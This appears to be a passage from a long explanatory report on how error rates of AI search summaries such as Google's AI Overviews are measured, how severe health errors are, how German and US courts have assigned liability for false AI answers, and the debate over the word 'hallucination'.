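*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* describes an automated version, in which a program learns which questions tend to produce errors and samples more of them. It used maths problems generated from templates, so the researchers controlled how common each version was. Only Google knows what share of searches are unusual, so an outside auditor can measure the failure rate within each group but can't reliably combine those into an overall rate. Failures in a group that nobody thought to oversample will probably go unnoticed.

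Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, can prove that a failure is possible and give engineers an example to work on. It can't estimate how often users encounter the failure, because the testers choose the queries. Targeted tests have the same limit. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes a test in which the nonprofit Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on. Some AI responses gave instructions for making deepfakes, and others handled searches about mental health crises poorly. Google disputes the report. Even an exact count of the bad responses wouldn't show how often children encounter them, because children may search for quite different things than the testers did.

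A red team that finds no failures doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate, because the rule of three requires a random sample and red teams choose their prompts deliberately. Google red-teamed AI Overviews before launch, but the feature still advised users to eat rocks.

User reports cover far more searches than any audit and can reveal failures that no tester imagined. But researchers can't convert a count of reports into an error rate unless they know what share of errors users report. A hundred reports could mean 1,000 errors if users report one in ten, or 100,000 if they report one in a thousand. Users are also more likely to notice advice to put glue on pizza than a plausible but wrong range for a blood test.

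Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that users have no way to report harm from health answers and that no record of it exists outside the platform. The first claim may be too strong, since Google does collect feedback, though a complaint about an answer is different from a report of an injury. Outsiders can consult public databases of AI incidents, but these, like other reports, don't show how often failures occur. For example, OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) records a set of bad health answers from press coverage, which is evidence only that they appeared.

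### Humanity's First Exam

Auditors can also ask the same question repeatedly and in different forms. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way on tasks that most people find easy. In one task, the model sees a picture and has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change details such as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture. The variants need the same skill but may have different answers. Each model answered every question six times without search or other tools. The consistency score is the estimated chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times.

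Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times and gets only one answer wrong, on the fourth question. It has 23 right answers out of 24, or 96%. But there are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth question, and only five of them leave out the wrong one, so the family's consistency score is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

| Model, at its highest tested effort | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
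|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models score between 96% and 98% on a single try but average 86% when they have to be right on all 16 tries. Some drop is inevitable because more tries give a model more chances to fail. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 tries right on only about 60% of questions. The real scores are higher because the failures cluster on certain questions. Averaged across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

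Repeating a question exposes occasional failures, but an auditor may have to test variants of the question to find one that a model always gets wrong. Among the 12 best models, when a model failed anywhere in a family of four variants, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. An auditor who tested only one variant would probably have picked an easier one.

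The scores do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, although most of the models they then evaluated came out later. More than half of the questions include a picture, and visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers also count refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of attempts, but counting those refusals and a few unfinished answers as correct would have raised its consistency score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

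The method would suit search, where the same query can produce different summaries. An auditor could run a question about a weedkiller many times in several wordings and estimate how reliably the system answers it. But the number of repeats limits how small a failure rate the test can reliably detect. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran 90 prompts about 100 times each on every model. By the rule of three, a prompt with 100 clean responses could still fail up to 3% of the time.

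### Forecasting from the worst results

Researchers have also tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) first estimates the probability that each test query produces a bad response. Two queries may both get safe responses on the first try, even if the chance of a bad response is one in a million for one and one in a hundred for the other. The paper then examines how this probability rises among the riskiest queries and extends the trend to a larger number of queries.

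As a simplified example, suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the riskiest 10 each have at least a 0.1% chance of producing a bad response, and the riskiest one has a 1% chance. These probabilities are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the exponent shrinks in magnitude by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Riskiest query among | Exponent | Chance of a bad response | Basis |
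|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | −2 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | About 5% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | About 13% | Forecast |

The real method fits the trend to the ten riskiest test queries. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate can warn a developer of trouble, but they are too rough to certify a rate of 1 in 7 million.

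The forecasts also assume that the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones, and ten queries are few for estimating a trend. The researchers forecast behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals, not false search answers. They could usually calculate the probabilities from the model's internal figures, whereas an outside auditor of AI Overviews would have to repeat each search many times to estimate them.

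Another approach is to make failures more common artificially, measure them and extrapolate back to normal conditions. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), one version of this method gave estimates within a factor of three of the reference rate in 30 of 35 tests. The failures included an unsafe way of comparing security tokens in code. The method gives no estimate if it finds fewer than two failures under the amplified conditions, or if the failure trend doesn't slope upwards, which is sensible because there would be little basis for extrapolation.

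### "Tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour

A small error rate can still mean a huge number of errors. Search Engine Land combined Oumi's results with Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that "tens of millions of answers every hour may be wrong". The full calculation is:

**Wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share that show an AI Overview × share of overviews that are wrong**

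Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. At a 9% error rate, the number of errors depends on how often searches show an overview.

| Share of searches with an AI Overview | Where the share comes from | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Every search shows one | 51 million |
| 50% | An assumption in TechRepublic's coverage | 26 million |
| Below about 22% | Implied by data from the search analytics company Ahrefs | Below about 11 million |
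| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues' trending searches | 7 million |

*Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) uses the 50% assumption and gives the total as 616 million a day. The Ahrefs figure comes from 146 million results pages. According to Search Engine Journal, 44.1% of the medical queries showed an AI Overview, more than double the overall rate, which puts the overall rate below about 22%.

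None of these totals is a measurement. The 51 million figure assumes that every search shows an AI Overview, which is false. The 7 million figure uses a measured display rate, but that rate comes from trending searches, about half of them on sport, while the 9% error rate comes from obscure factual questions. Measuring the total would require both rates to come from the same representative sample of searches.

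The total also depends on what counts as an error. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* also multiplies failure rates by the number of queries, but repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 58% of AI Overviews had at least one claim that failed a source check. Counting every such Overview as an error would raise the total from 7 million to about 45 million an hour at the same display rate.

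Even so, the number of wrong answers is almost certainly large. At a display rate of 13.7%, Google would show about 78 million overviews an hour. The error rate would have to be below 1.3% for the number of wrong ones to fall under a million an hour, and below 0.13% for it to fall under 100,000. "Millions an hour" is plausible, but nobody outside Google has the data to confirm it.

### Frequency and severity in health answers

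Counting errors gives a wrong museum date the same weight as bad advice to a cancer patient. For an investigation published in January 2026, the Guardian showed AI Overviews on health to charities and medical experts. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could leave a patient too unwell for treatment, Search Engine Journal reported. The mental health charity Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice".

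According to Gizmodo, the answers about liver blood tests gave "masses of numbers" with little context and did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with liver disease could conclude that an abnormal result was normal and delay seeing a doctor.

Google said many of the disputed answers were "not inaccurate" and that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews are accurate. For the liver tests, this could be true without answering the criticism, because a range can be correct for some patients and misleading for others. Google was defending how often its health answers are right, but the charities were describing the harm the wrong ones could do. The Guardian's cases can't establish an error rate, and there could still be a dangerous number of serious errors even if the vast majority of answers are accurate.

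AI Overviews later disappeared for two of the liver queries, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". But ARY News reported in *Google removes AI Overviews for liver tests following report on misleading data* that similar searches, such as "lft reference range", could still produce an AI Overview. An auditor who repeated only the original wording would have concluded that the problem was gone.

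A measure can combine frequency with severity by giving serious errors more weight. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) multiplies critical failures by 3, high-severity ones by 2, medium ones by 1 and low ones by 0.5, then compares the total with a maximum for each use of the system. The result can depend heavily on the weights chosen.

| Errors per 1,000 answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity | 90 | 20 |
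| Critical | 0 | 10 |
| Weighted total, critical errors × 3 | 45 | 40 |
| Weighted total, critical errors × 100 | 45 | 1,010 |

With the published weights, System B looks slightly better, although ten of its answers could do critical harm. Those weights treat one critical error as equal to six trivial ones, a ratio that seems far too low for medical advice. No choice of weights will satisfy everyone, so auditors should publish the number of errors at each severity level as well as any weighted total.

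Medicine already has scales for grading harm. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses one based on a World Health Organization framework, with five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. "Severe" includes outcomes that shorten life or require major treatment. If Jewell is right about the pancreatic cancer advice, it could be graded severe. In the 2026 study, however, clinicians graded wrong recommendations that the researchers had put into the prompts to see whether models would repeat the more dangerous ones.

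*First, do NOHARM* (2025) comes closer to measuring how severe errors in AI advice are. It introduced a test built from 100 real cases in which doctors had consulted specialists, with 1,000 altered versions. A panel of 29 doctors judged whether possible actions would help or harm the patient. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports results for 20 models and four clinical tools with retrieval. Their advice had the potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which claim-by-claim checks miss.

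Average accuracy can hide omissions too. In *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, every chatbot's answers about shingles had a median accuracy score of 4.00. Yet reviewers classified 66 of the 230 answers as potentially unsafe, often because the answers did not make clear when a patient needed urgent care, such as when shingles affects the eye.

None of these tests covered AI Overviews, and all of them assessed potential harm. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the research, found no direct evidence of how often wrong AI advice leads to complications, hospital stays or deaths. Measuring this would require tracking what patients do after they read an answer.

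The rate of severe errors in AI Overviews is easier to measure. An auditor could draw health searches at random and have doctors grade the summaries on a clinical scale, including what they leave out. If 3,000 summaries had no severe errors, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 1,000. Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview for 26.6% of their health queries, so collecting 3,000 summaries would take roughly 11,000 searches. Doctors made 12,747 judgements for *First, do NOHARM*, so grading 3,000 summaries would be realistic.

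## How the type of error affects legal responsibility

Courts rarely need an error rate, because a lawsuit usually concerns one false statement and the person or company it harmed. A judge has to decide who made the statement and whether that party is liable for it, and the type of error can affect both decisions.

On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating several claims about two publishing companies in AI Overviews. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that this was the first German ruling to hold Google directly responsible for defamatory content in an AI Overview. The German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), shows which features of the error made Google responsible.

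### The false claims about two publishers

The companies are a Munich publishing house with 12 imprints and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for Verlagshaus24, the house's online shop, together with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested that word after the company's name.

The AI Overview began by confirming that the company "is known for dubious business practices". It listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers how to protect themselves. A search six days later produced a similar overview, which added that the company sent unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many people could not remember.

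Both overviews cited a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. None of the other linked pages connected the publishers with the companies the overviews associated with them. The system had apparently attributed complaints about one business to another, the error Forrester calls entity conflation.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A later overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the "dubious" company, according to the English translation of the judgment by Munich Regional Court I. The system could therefore distinguish between the companies at least some of the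 time.

### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

German law distinguishes between a party that makes a harmful statement and one that only helps others spread it. Courts have put search engines in the second group. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. It reasoned that a search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and can't check all those pages, and that people could not make sense of the internet without search engines.

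Google relied on that ruling, but the Munich court put the company in the first group. A court can order someone in that group to stop making a statement even if it doesn't find them at fault.

The court first considered the form of the answer. A results page shows links and short extracts, but the overviews answered "yes" to the user's question, arranged the material under new headings and gave advice, in a structure that no linked page had. The court concluded that the overviews were Google's own statements, because Google introduced the AI and only Google can influence its algorithms.

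The court put most weight on the claims that appeared in no source. The AI Overview connected the publishers with the other companies, a connection that none of the search results made.

The court also considered whom the publishers could sue if Google were not responsible. They had no claim against the law firm, because its article did not accuse them of anything. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, the publishers would have no adequate remedy against a false statement that took some investigation to disprove.

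PPC Land describes these as the three grounds of the judgment, but they differ in scope. Almost every AI Overview rewrites its sources in new words, so the argument about form could make Google responsible for nearly all of them. The arguments about missing sources and missing remedies apply only when an overview contains something its sources do not.

Google's ability to check its overviews strengthened the case against it. The Federal Court of Justice had excused search engines partly because they can't investigate other people's websites. The Munich court said Google could compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone, and had not done so even after the publishers complained. Auditors already use software to make this comparison. It should have been easy here, since the article at the top of the list never mentioned the publishers.

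### Google's defences

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically and had not adopted it. The court rejected this argument because the information about the publishers' ties to the other companies did not come from other people. Google also argued that the complaints had not shown an obvious violation, because it could not know whether those ties existed. The court did not accept that Google's duty to check covered only obvious violations.

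At the hearing, Google also argued that users can follow the links and that they know not to blindly trust AI-generated information. The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it excused the statement. German press law protects people from false headlines, even if the article inside corrects the headline, because some readers look only at the front page. The court applied the same rule to AI Overviews, which make sense without the linked pages. It also pointed out that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

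The overviews carried the heading "Übersicht mit KI" ("AI Overview"), and a menu beside it led to further information about the source, but the court found nothing in the text to suggest that it was unreliable. The court did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would have changed the result. Its reasoning suggests, however, that a general warning that overviews are sometimes wrong would probably not protect Google from liability for a false one.

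Google objected that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search. The court rejected this argument because Google had offered no evidence for it. The judges added that people can use a search engine without AI Overviews, so the special protection for search engines did not have to cover AI Overviews.

Google also said the disputed text no longer appeared. The risk of repetition remained, because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and could not rule out that its system would generate the claims again.

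### Which claims the court banned

The publishers won on most of their claims but not all of them.

| Claim about the publishers | Possible source | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are known for scams or dubious practices | The overview's own conclusion | Banned | An opinion that rested on a false connection |
| They have ties to certain other companies | No linked page | Banned | A sworn statement denied it, and Google offered no evidence |
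| They lure customers into subscription traps | Not in the reviews Google submitted | Banned | An opinion with no factual basis |
| One of them bills people after phone calls that never happened | The law firm's article about another business | Banned | Untrue |
| They demand more money after payment, withhold paid content and can't be reached | Perhaps individual customer reviews | Banned | Google had to prove it and did not |
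| They work with a particular debt collector | Not established | Not banned | The publishers had to disprove it and did not |
| They sell subscriptions in a dubious way and collect debts | In neither overview, according to the court | Not banned | At most a conclusion that readers might draw |

The court seems to have been mistaken about the last claim. The first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends with a warning that this is a known scheme that sells subscriptions dubiously and uses debt collection. The judges may have thought that those words described the scheme and not the publishers, but they did not explain this.

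The court compared the overviews with the linked pages to decide whether the statements were Google's own, but it considered whether the statements were true to decide whether Google could lawfully make them. An auditor who only checked sources might have accepted the claim about withheld content, since some customers had said in reviews that they paid for subscriptions and did not receive them. The court still banned the claim, because reviews by unknown users did not prove it.

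When neither side could establish the truth, the result depended on which side had the burden of proof. Google had to prove claims that seriously damaged the publishers' reputation. The claim about the debt collector was less damaging, so the publishers had to disprove it. Liu and colleagues would mark an unproved claim "unknown" and not count it as a hallucination. A court has to decide either way, and this one treated the more damaging unknown claims as false.

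The claim about dubious practices was harder to classify because it mixed fact and opinion. German law strongly protects opinions, even unreasonable ones. But this opinion rested on a false connection with other companies, and the court gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it. No one at Google was expressing a belief about the publishers, and the court saw the overview mainly as a commercial service.

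### The state of the case

The ruling is a preliminary injunction, a fast way to stop a harm before a full trial. The publishers only had to make their case credible, for example with sworn statements, and the court did not consider damages. Each violation of the order can cost Google up to €250,000. Google must also pay 80% of the court fees.

Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported on 12 June that the ruling was not final. Xpert.Digital quotes Google: "We disagree with the ruling and plan to appeal."

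Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists related rulings by two other German courts. A Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and a Hamm court ruled under unfair-competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That case may matter more than Google's appeal in Munich, which concerns a preliminary injunction and so cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice under German procedure.

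### If the cited page had made the claim

If a blog falsely accuses a lawn-care company of fraud and an AI Overview repeats the accusation accurately, the overview would pass a check against its source. But the company would suffer the same harm as if the model had invented the claim.

Much of the Munich court's reasoning would no longer apply. The accusation would have a source, and the company could sue the blogger if it could find them. Comparing the overview with the blog would not reveal the error, so Google would have to investigate the company itself, which is the kind of work the Federal Court of Justice said search engines should not have to do.

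Even so, Google might lose. The Munich court held that Google had adopted any claims it took from customer reviews, because the overviews reworded them. On that reasoning, the statement that the company "is known for fraud" would probably count as Google's own, even though the same claim appears in the blog. The wording "one blog accuses the company of fraud" would be easier to defend because it does not endorse the accusation. But the injunction forbids Google from spreading the claims as well as asserting them, so attribution might not be enough.

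Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) viewed the same product very differently. A perfume company objected that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode named its brands when users asked for cheaper imitations. The court refused an injunction, partly because it thought a reasonably attentive user understands that the AI summarises other people's pages. It did not regard the summaries as Google's own content or think Google had to distance itself from them.

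The Berlin case is only a rough guide to defamation because the perfume company had to meet a different legal test, showing that Google used its trademarks in Google's own commercial communication. The company also made clear that it was not asking whether Google had failed to act after a complaint. Nobody in the case claimed that the AI had misreported the pages.

Both results could therefore be right. Google could be passing on other people's statements when it summarises accurately, and making its own when its system adds something. But the courts' reasons conflict more than their results. The Munich court emphasised Google's control over its algorithms, while LG Berlin II found that Google did not influence which sources the AI used. The Berlin finding is hard to reconcile with Google's own account of its 2024 fixes, which included limiting satire and forum posts as sources. The Munich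 court seems right about control, even if accurate summaries deserve more protection than invented claims.

### The Frankfurt decision

In September 2025, a Frankfurt court considered a complaint from a group of doctors about an AI Overview's description of penis enlargement surgery. According to heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the overview wrongly stated that surgeons sever a hidden part of the penis and move it outwards. The doctors said their websites lost visitors as a result.

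They relied on competition law rather than defamation, so they had to show that a dominant company had unreasonably obstructed their business. The court accepted that a false AI Overview could do this, especially on a health topic, but refused the injunction. heise reports that the judges thought the rest of the overview corrected the error for an average user. PPC Land quotes a slightly different conclusion, that the overview was "ultimately not false" when read in full.

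In effect, the Frankfurt court judged the answer as a whole, even though one claim in it would have failed if checked on its own. The same approach would not have helped Google in Munich, where the headings, the advice and the closing warning all reinforced the false accusation.

The Frankfurt judges did not decide whether an AI Overview is Google's own statement, but Vetrugno includes the case in what he calls a convergence of German courts. "Convergence" is too strong, since the doctors in the Frankfurt case lost on the facts and the Berlin court rejected the idea that the summaries were Google's own content.

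### Disclaimers and fault in the American cases

In the United States, a plaintiff seeking damages for defamation usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault, so warnings and error rates matter more there than they did in Munich.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon found that this was wrong and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for the company without a trial.

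The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT's responses had included a warning that it could not open the document, OpenAI warned users that the chatbot could make errors, and Riehl already knew that its output could be made up. The warnings also supported OpenAI's argument that it had taken reasonable care.

Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it released a product that it knew would sometimes produce false statements. The court replied that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every defamatory error, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew this particular statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, not just that it knew its system made some errors.

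| | The Munich publishers | *Walters v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff wanted | An order to stop | Damages |
| Did the plaintiff have to prove fault? | No | Yes |
| Reader the court considered | A casual user of Google | A journalist who knew ChatGPT's limits |
| Effect of warnings or links | Did not excuse the statement | Helped OpenAI |
| Complaints before the lawsuit | Two, followed by a similar overview | Walters had not asked for a correction |
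| Result | Most of the claims banned | Judgment for OpenAI |

The Georgia result depended heavily on two facts: Riehl was the only known reader, and he did not believe the claim. It gives much less support to a disclaimer on a search page that many people read, because some of them may act on the answer.

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* is closer to that situation. PPC Land reports that Wolf River, a Minnesota solar installer, sued in March 2025 after Google's AI generated a false claim that an attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River alleges that customers cancelled contracts because of the claim. If it proves this, Google could not argue, as OpenAI did, that nobody believed the statement. Wolf River may also find it easier to prove fault, because a private business usually does not have to meet the standard that applied to Walters.

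The conservative activist Robby Starbuck filed another suit against Google in October 2025, for $15 million. Neither complaint establishes that Google is liable.

The source of a false claim may also matter in these cases. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. A company could try to use it to defend an accurate summary of a defamatory page. That defence is much harder to make for a claim that doesn't appear on any page, since no one else provided it.

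### When a company advertises its hallucination rate

Regulators have also challenged companies' claims about how often their systems fail. In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' medical records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy claims were probably false and could mislead hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law, and the settlement did not include a fine.

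Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either disclose what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor assess its product and support its claims. It must also tell customers about known ways the software could cause harm.

The disclosure requirement addresses the right problem. Without a definition, a hospital can't tell whether leaving out an allergy counts as a severe hallucination, or whether the rate is per sentence, summary or patient. The method of measurement matters just as much. By the rule of three, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If a judge model did the checking, the hospital would also need to know how many severe errors the model missed.

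The settlement does not establish the software's true error rate. Disclosure lets a buyer see when a low rate comes from a narrow definition, though it would not by itself make a bad product safe. A similar disclosure rule would have helped the lawyers who read LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" promise.

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but it had developed the tool mainly on academic writing, and the FTC said independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. The FTC's order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. The case was about accuracy, not hallucination, but using SimpleQA scores to predict errors in ordinary searches has the same problem of applying results from one kind of material to another.

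The UK goes further in one respect by requiring Google to explain how it measures the factuality of its search features even if Google does not advertise an error rate.

### Whether the name of an error hides who is responsible

Critics object that terms such as "hallucination" and "edge case" make a company's mistake sound like an accident. "Hallucination" directs attention to the model, and "edge case" to the user's query. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that after the Munich ruling, Google again referred to missed context and misread pages, and added that people can "dig deeper and verify". All this may be true, but Google still decided to publish the summaries.

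The Munich error is particularly hard to dismiss as an edge case because the user searched for a company's name and a word that Google had suggested. Even if the search had been rare, the publishers would have had the same interest in not being described to readers as frauds.

Vetrugno argues that responsibility should follow control, so a company's directors must govern the system that produces the outputs but do not have to understand every one. This seems a better test than whether anyone intended or predicted the mistake, because probably nobody at Google foresaw a false claim about these two publishers.

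However, the critics may overestimate how much the words matter in court. The Munich judges compared the text with its sources and asked whether the claims were true, which did not require a definition of hallucination. Calling the error a hallucination would probably have hurt Google, because it is harder to blame another website for a claim that the model invented. Google has a legal reason as well as a technical one to say that AI Overviews rarely make things up and that their errors usually come from the web.

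But companies might withdraw useful answers if they had to pay for every error. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, warns that treating every response as the provider's own statement could greatly expand liability and encourage companies to restrict too much content. For example, accurate warnings about scams help people avoid losing money, but a dishonest company has as much reason to complain about them as a falsely accused one. PPC Land reports that German businesses already systematically use EU rules to get online reviews removed.

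There is less evidence that liability would make AI search unworkable. Google argued this in Munich without supporting it. heise reports that Google has cut the share of AI Overviews on sensitive topics such as medicine, sometimes to below 1%, to reduce risk. But Xu and colleagues still got overviews for many health queries in 2026, so any such limit evidently did not apply to all health queries.

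The Munich ruling also does not create liability for every error. Defamation law would not cover a wrong film date or the advice to eat rocks, because neither damages anyone's reputation. The publishers obtained an order to stop but no compensation. The court left open whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains. Grünecker suggests that this duty could matter more to search companies than whose statement it is.

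Requiring Google to compare disputed claims with their sources after a complaint seems a reasonable compromise. It would protect accurate warnings better than making Google delete whatever a company disliked, and it would require only a check that Google can make. Its main weakness is that readers may believe a false claim before anyone complains.

To protect the publishers, Google would have to block the false connection itself. If it deleted only one bad summary, the next one might make the same claim in different words.

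## How errors and their names affect users' trust

Judges could decide the Munich case without defining "hallucination", but many critics of the word worry more about its effect on readers. They argue that it gives people a false idea of how AI goes wrong and whom to blame. Experiments could test whether it does, but so far they have mostly tested the effects of citations, warnings and the errors themselves.

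### The case against the word

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as a voice heard in an empty room, but language models don't perceive anything. Østergaard and colleagues argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that AI errors come from data and prompts, not from a missing stimulus, and that the metaphor adds to the stigma of mental illness by tying it to faulty software (as described in Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, *AI Hallucinations*, 2024). Ji and colleagues had defended the term by arguing that a hallucination is unreal but feels real, though a chatbot's false answer seems real to the reader, not to the system.

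*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports that some writers also think the word "hallucination" makes errors sound like an "amusing quirk", which would help to excuse the company responsible. Some indirect evidence for this concern comes from Petersen and Almor, who found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affects how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). "Hallucinate" is a verb for something with a mind, so it might have a similar effect, but that is a guess.

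The best-supported complaint about the word "hallucination" is that it covers too many different faults. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for papers published between January 2013 and October 2023 and found 333 that defined AI hallucination in the context of language models. The definitions differed even within a single field. In machine translation, one paper described hallucinated output as "fluent but irrelevant", another as "fluent but inadequate" and a third as abnormal and unrelated to the source. Hardly any definitions came from outside computer science before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but afterwards researchers in medicine and other fields wrote their own.

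### Confabulation, fabrication and bullshit

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" in its guidance on generative AI. Doctors use this word for patients who fill gaps in their memory with false recollections they believe. It suits a model that answers from memory and, unlike "hallucination", doesn't imply perception. But Maleki and colleagues point out that it also has links to mental illness, so the objection about stigma mostly still applies. One paper in their review defines confabulation as any response that sounds plausible but is incorrect, which makes it about as broad as "hallucination".

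Maleki and colleagues prefer three narrower terms. "Fact fabrication" means inventing information, "stochastic parroting" means repeating patterns from the training data without understanding them, and "hasty generalization" means making a strong claim from limited data. "Fabrication" describes the invented idioms well but does not fit a misread page. In everyday English, it can also suggest intent, as when someone fabricates evidence.

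The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished it from lying. A liar pays attention to the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. In 2024, Hicks and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They argued that a model is indifferent to the truth rather than misperceiving it, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026). According to *Hallucinating with AI*, Gunkel and Coghlan replied in 2025 that "bullshit" is also anthropomorphic. Their objection is reasonable, since people who object to describing software as having perceptions should also object to describing it as having attitudes.

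The terms also differ in which errors they cover.

| Term | An invented idiom | A misread height for the Eiffel Tower | A joke copied accurately as fact | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Yes | By most definitions | By some definitions | Suggests perception |
| Confabulation | Yes | By some definitions | By some definitions | Also a medical term |
| Fabrication | Yes | No | No | Can suggest intent |
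| Bullshit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covers correct answers too |

The last drawback is that an auditor could not use "bullshit" to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which measuring an error rate requires. Frankfurt's term describes how a statement is produced, not whether it is true, so a model that generates text without regard for truth produces bullshit even when it gives the right date.

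Defenders of "hallucination" can reply that it is too late to remove the word. "Hallucinate" was a word of the year for 2023, and Dictionary.com reported a 46% rise in searches for it. Müller and colleagues take the criticisms seriously but still use the word in the name of their scale. They argue that users encounter confidently stated falsehoods, whatever people call the problem, and have to decide what to do about them.

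This is a good reason to keep the word in conversation, where a substitute would need explaining every time. The word alone isn't enough when reporting a measurement, but a new word wouldn't help much either. Someone reading about a "confabulation rate" of 5% still wouldn't know what the answers were checked against, which is the question Liu and colleagues ask about hallucination rates. Naming the particular fault, such as a misreading or a missing source, is more informative than using any general term.

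### Whether meeting an error lowers trust

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who had used a language model, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant one.

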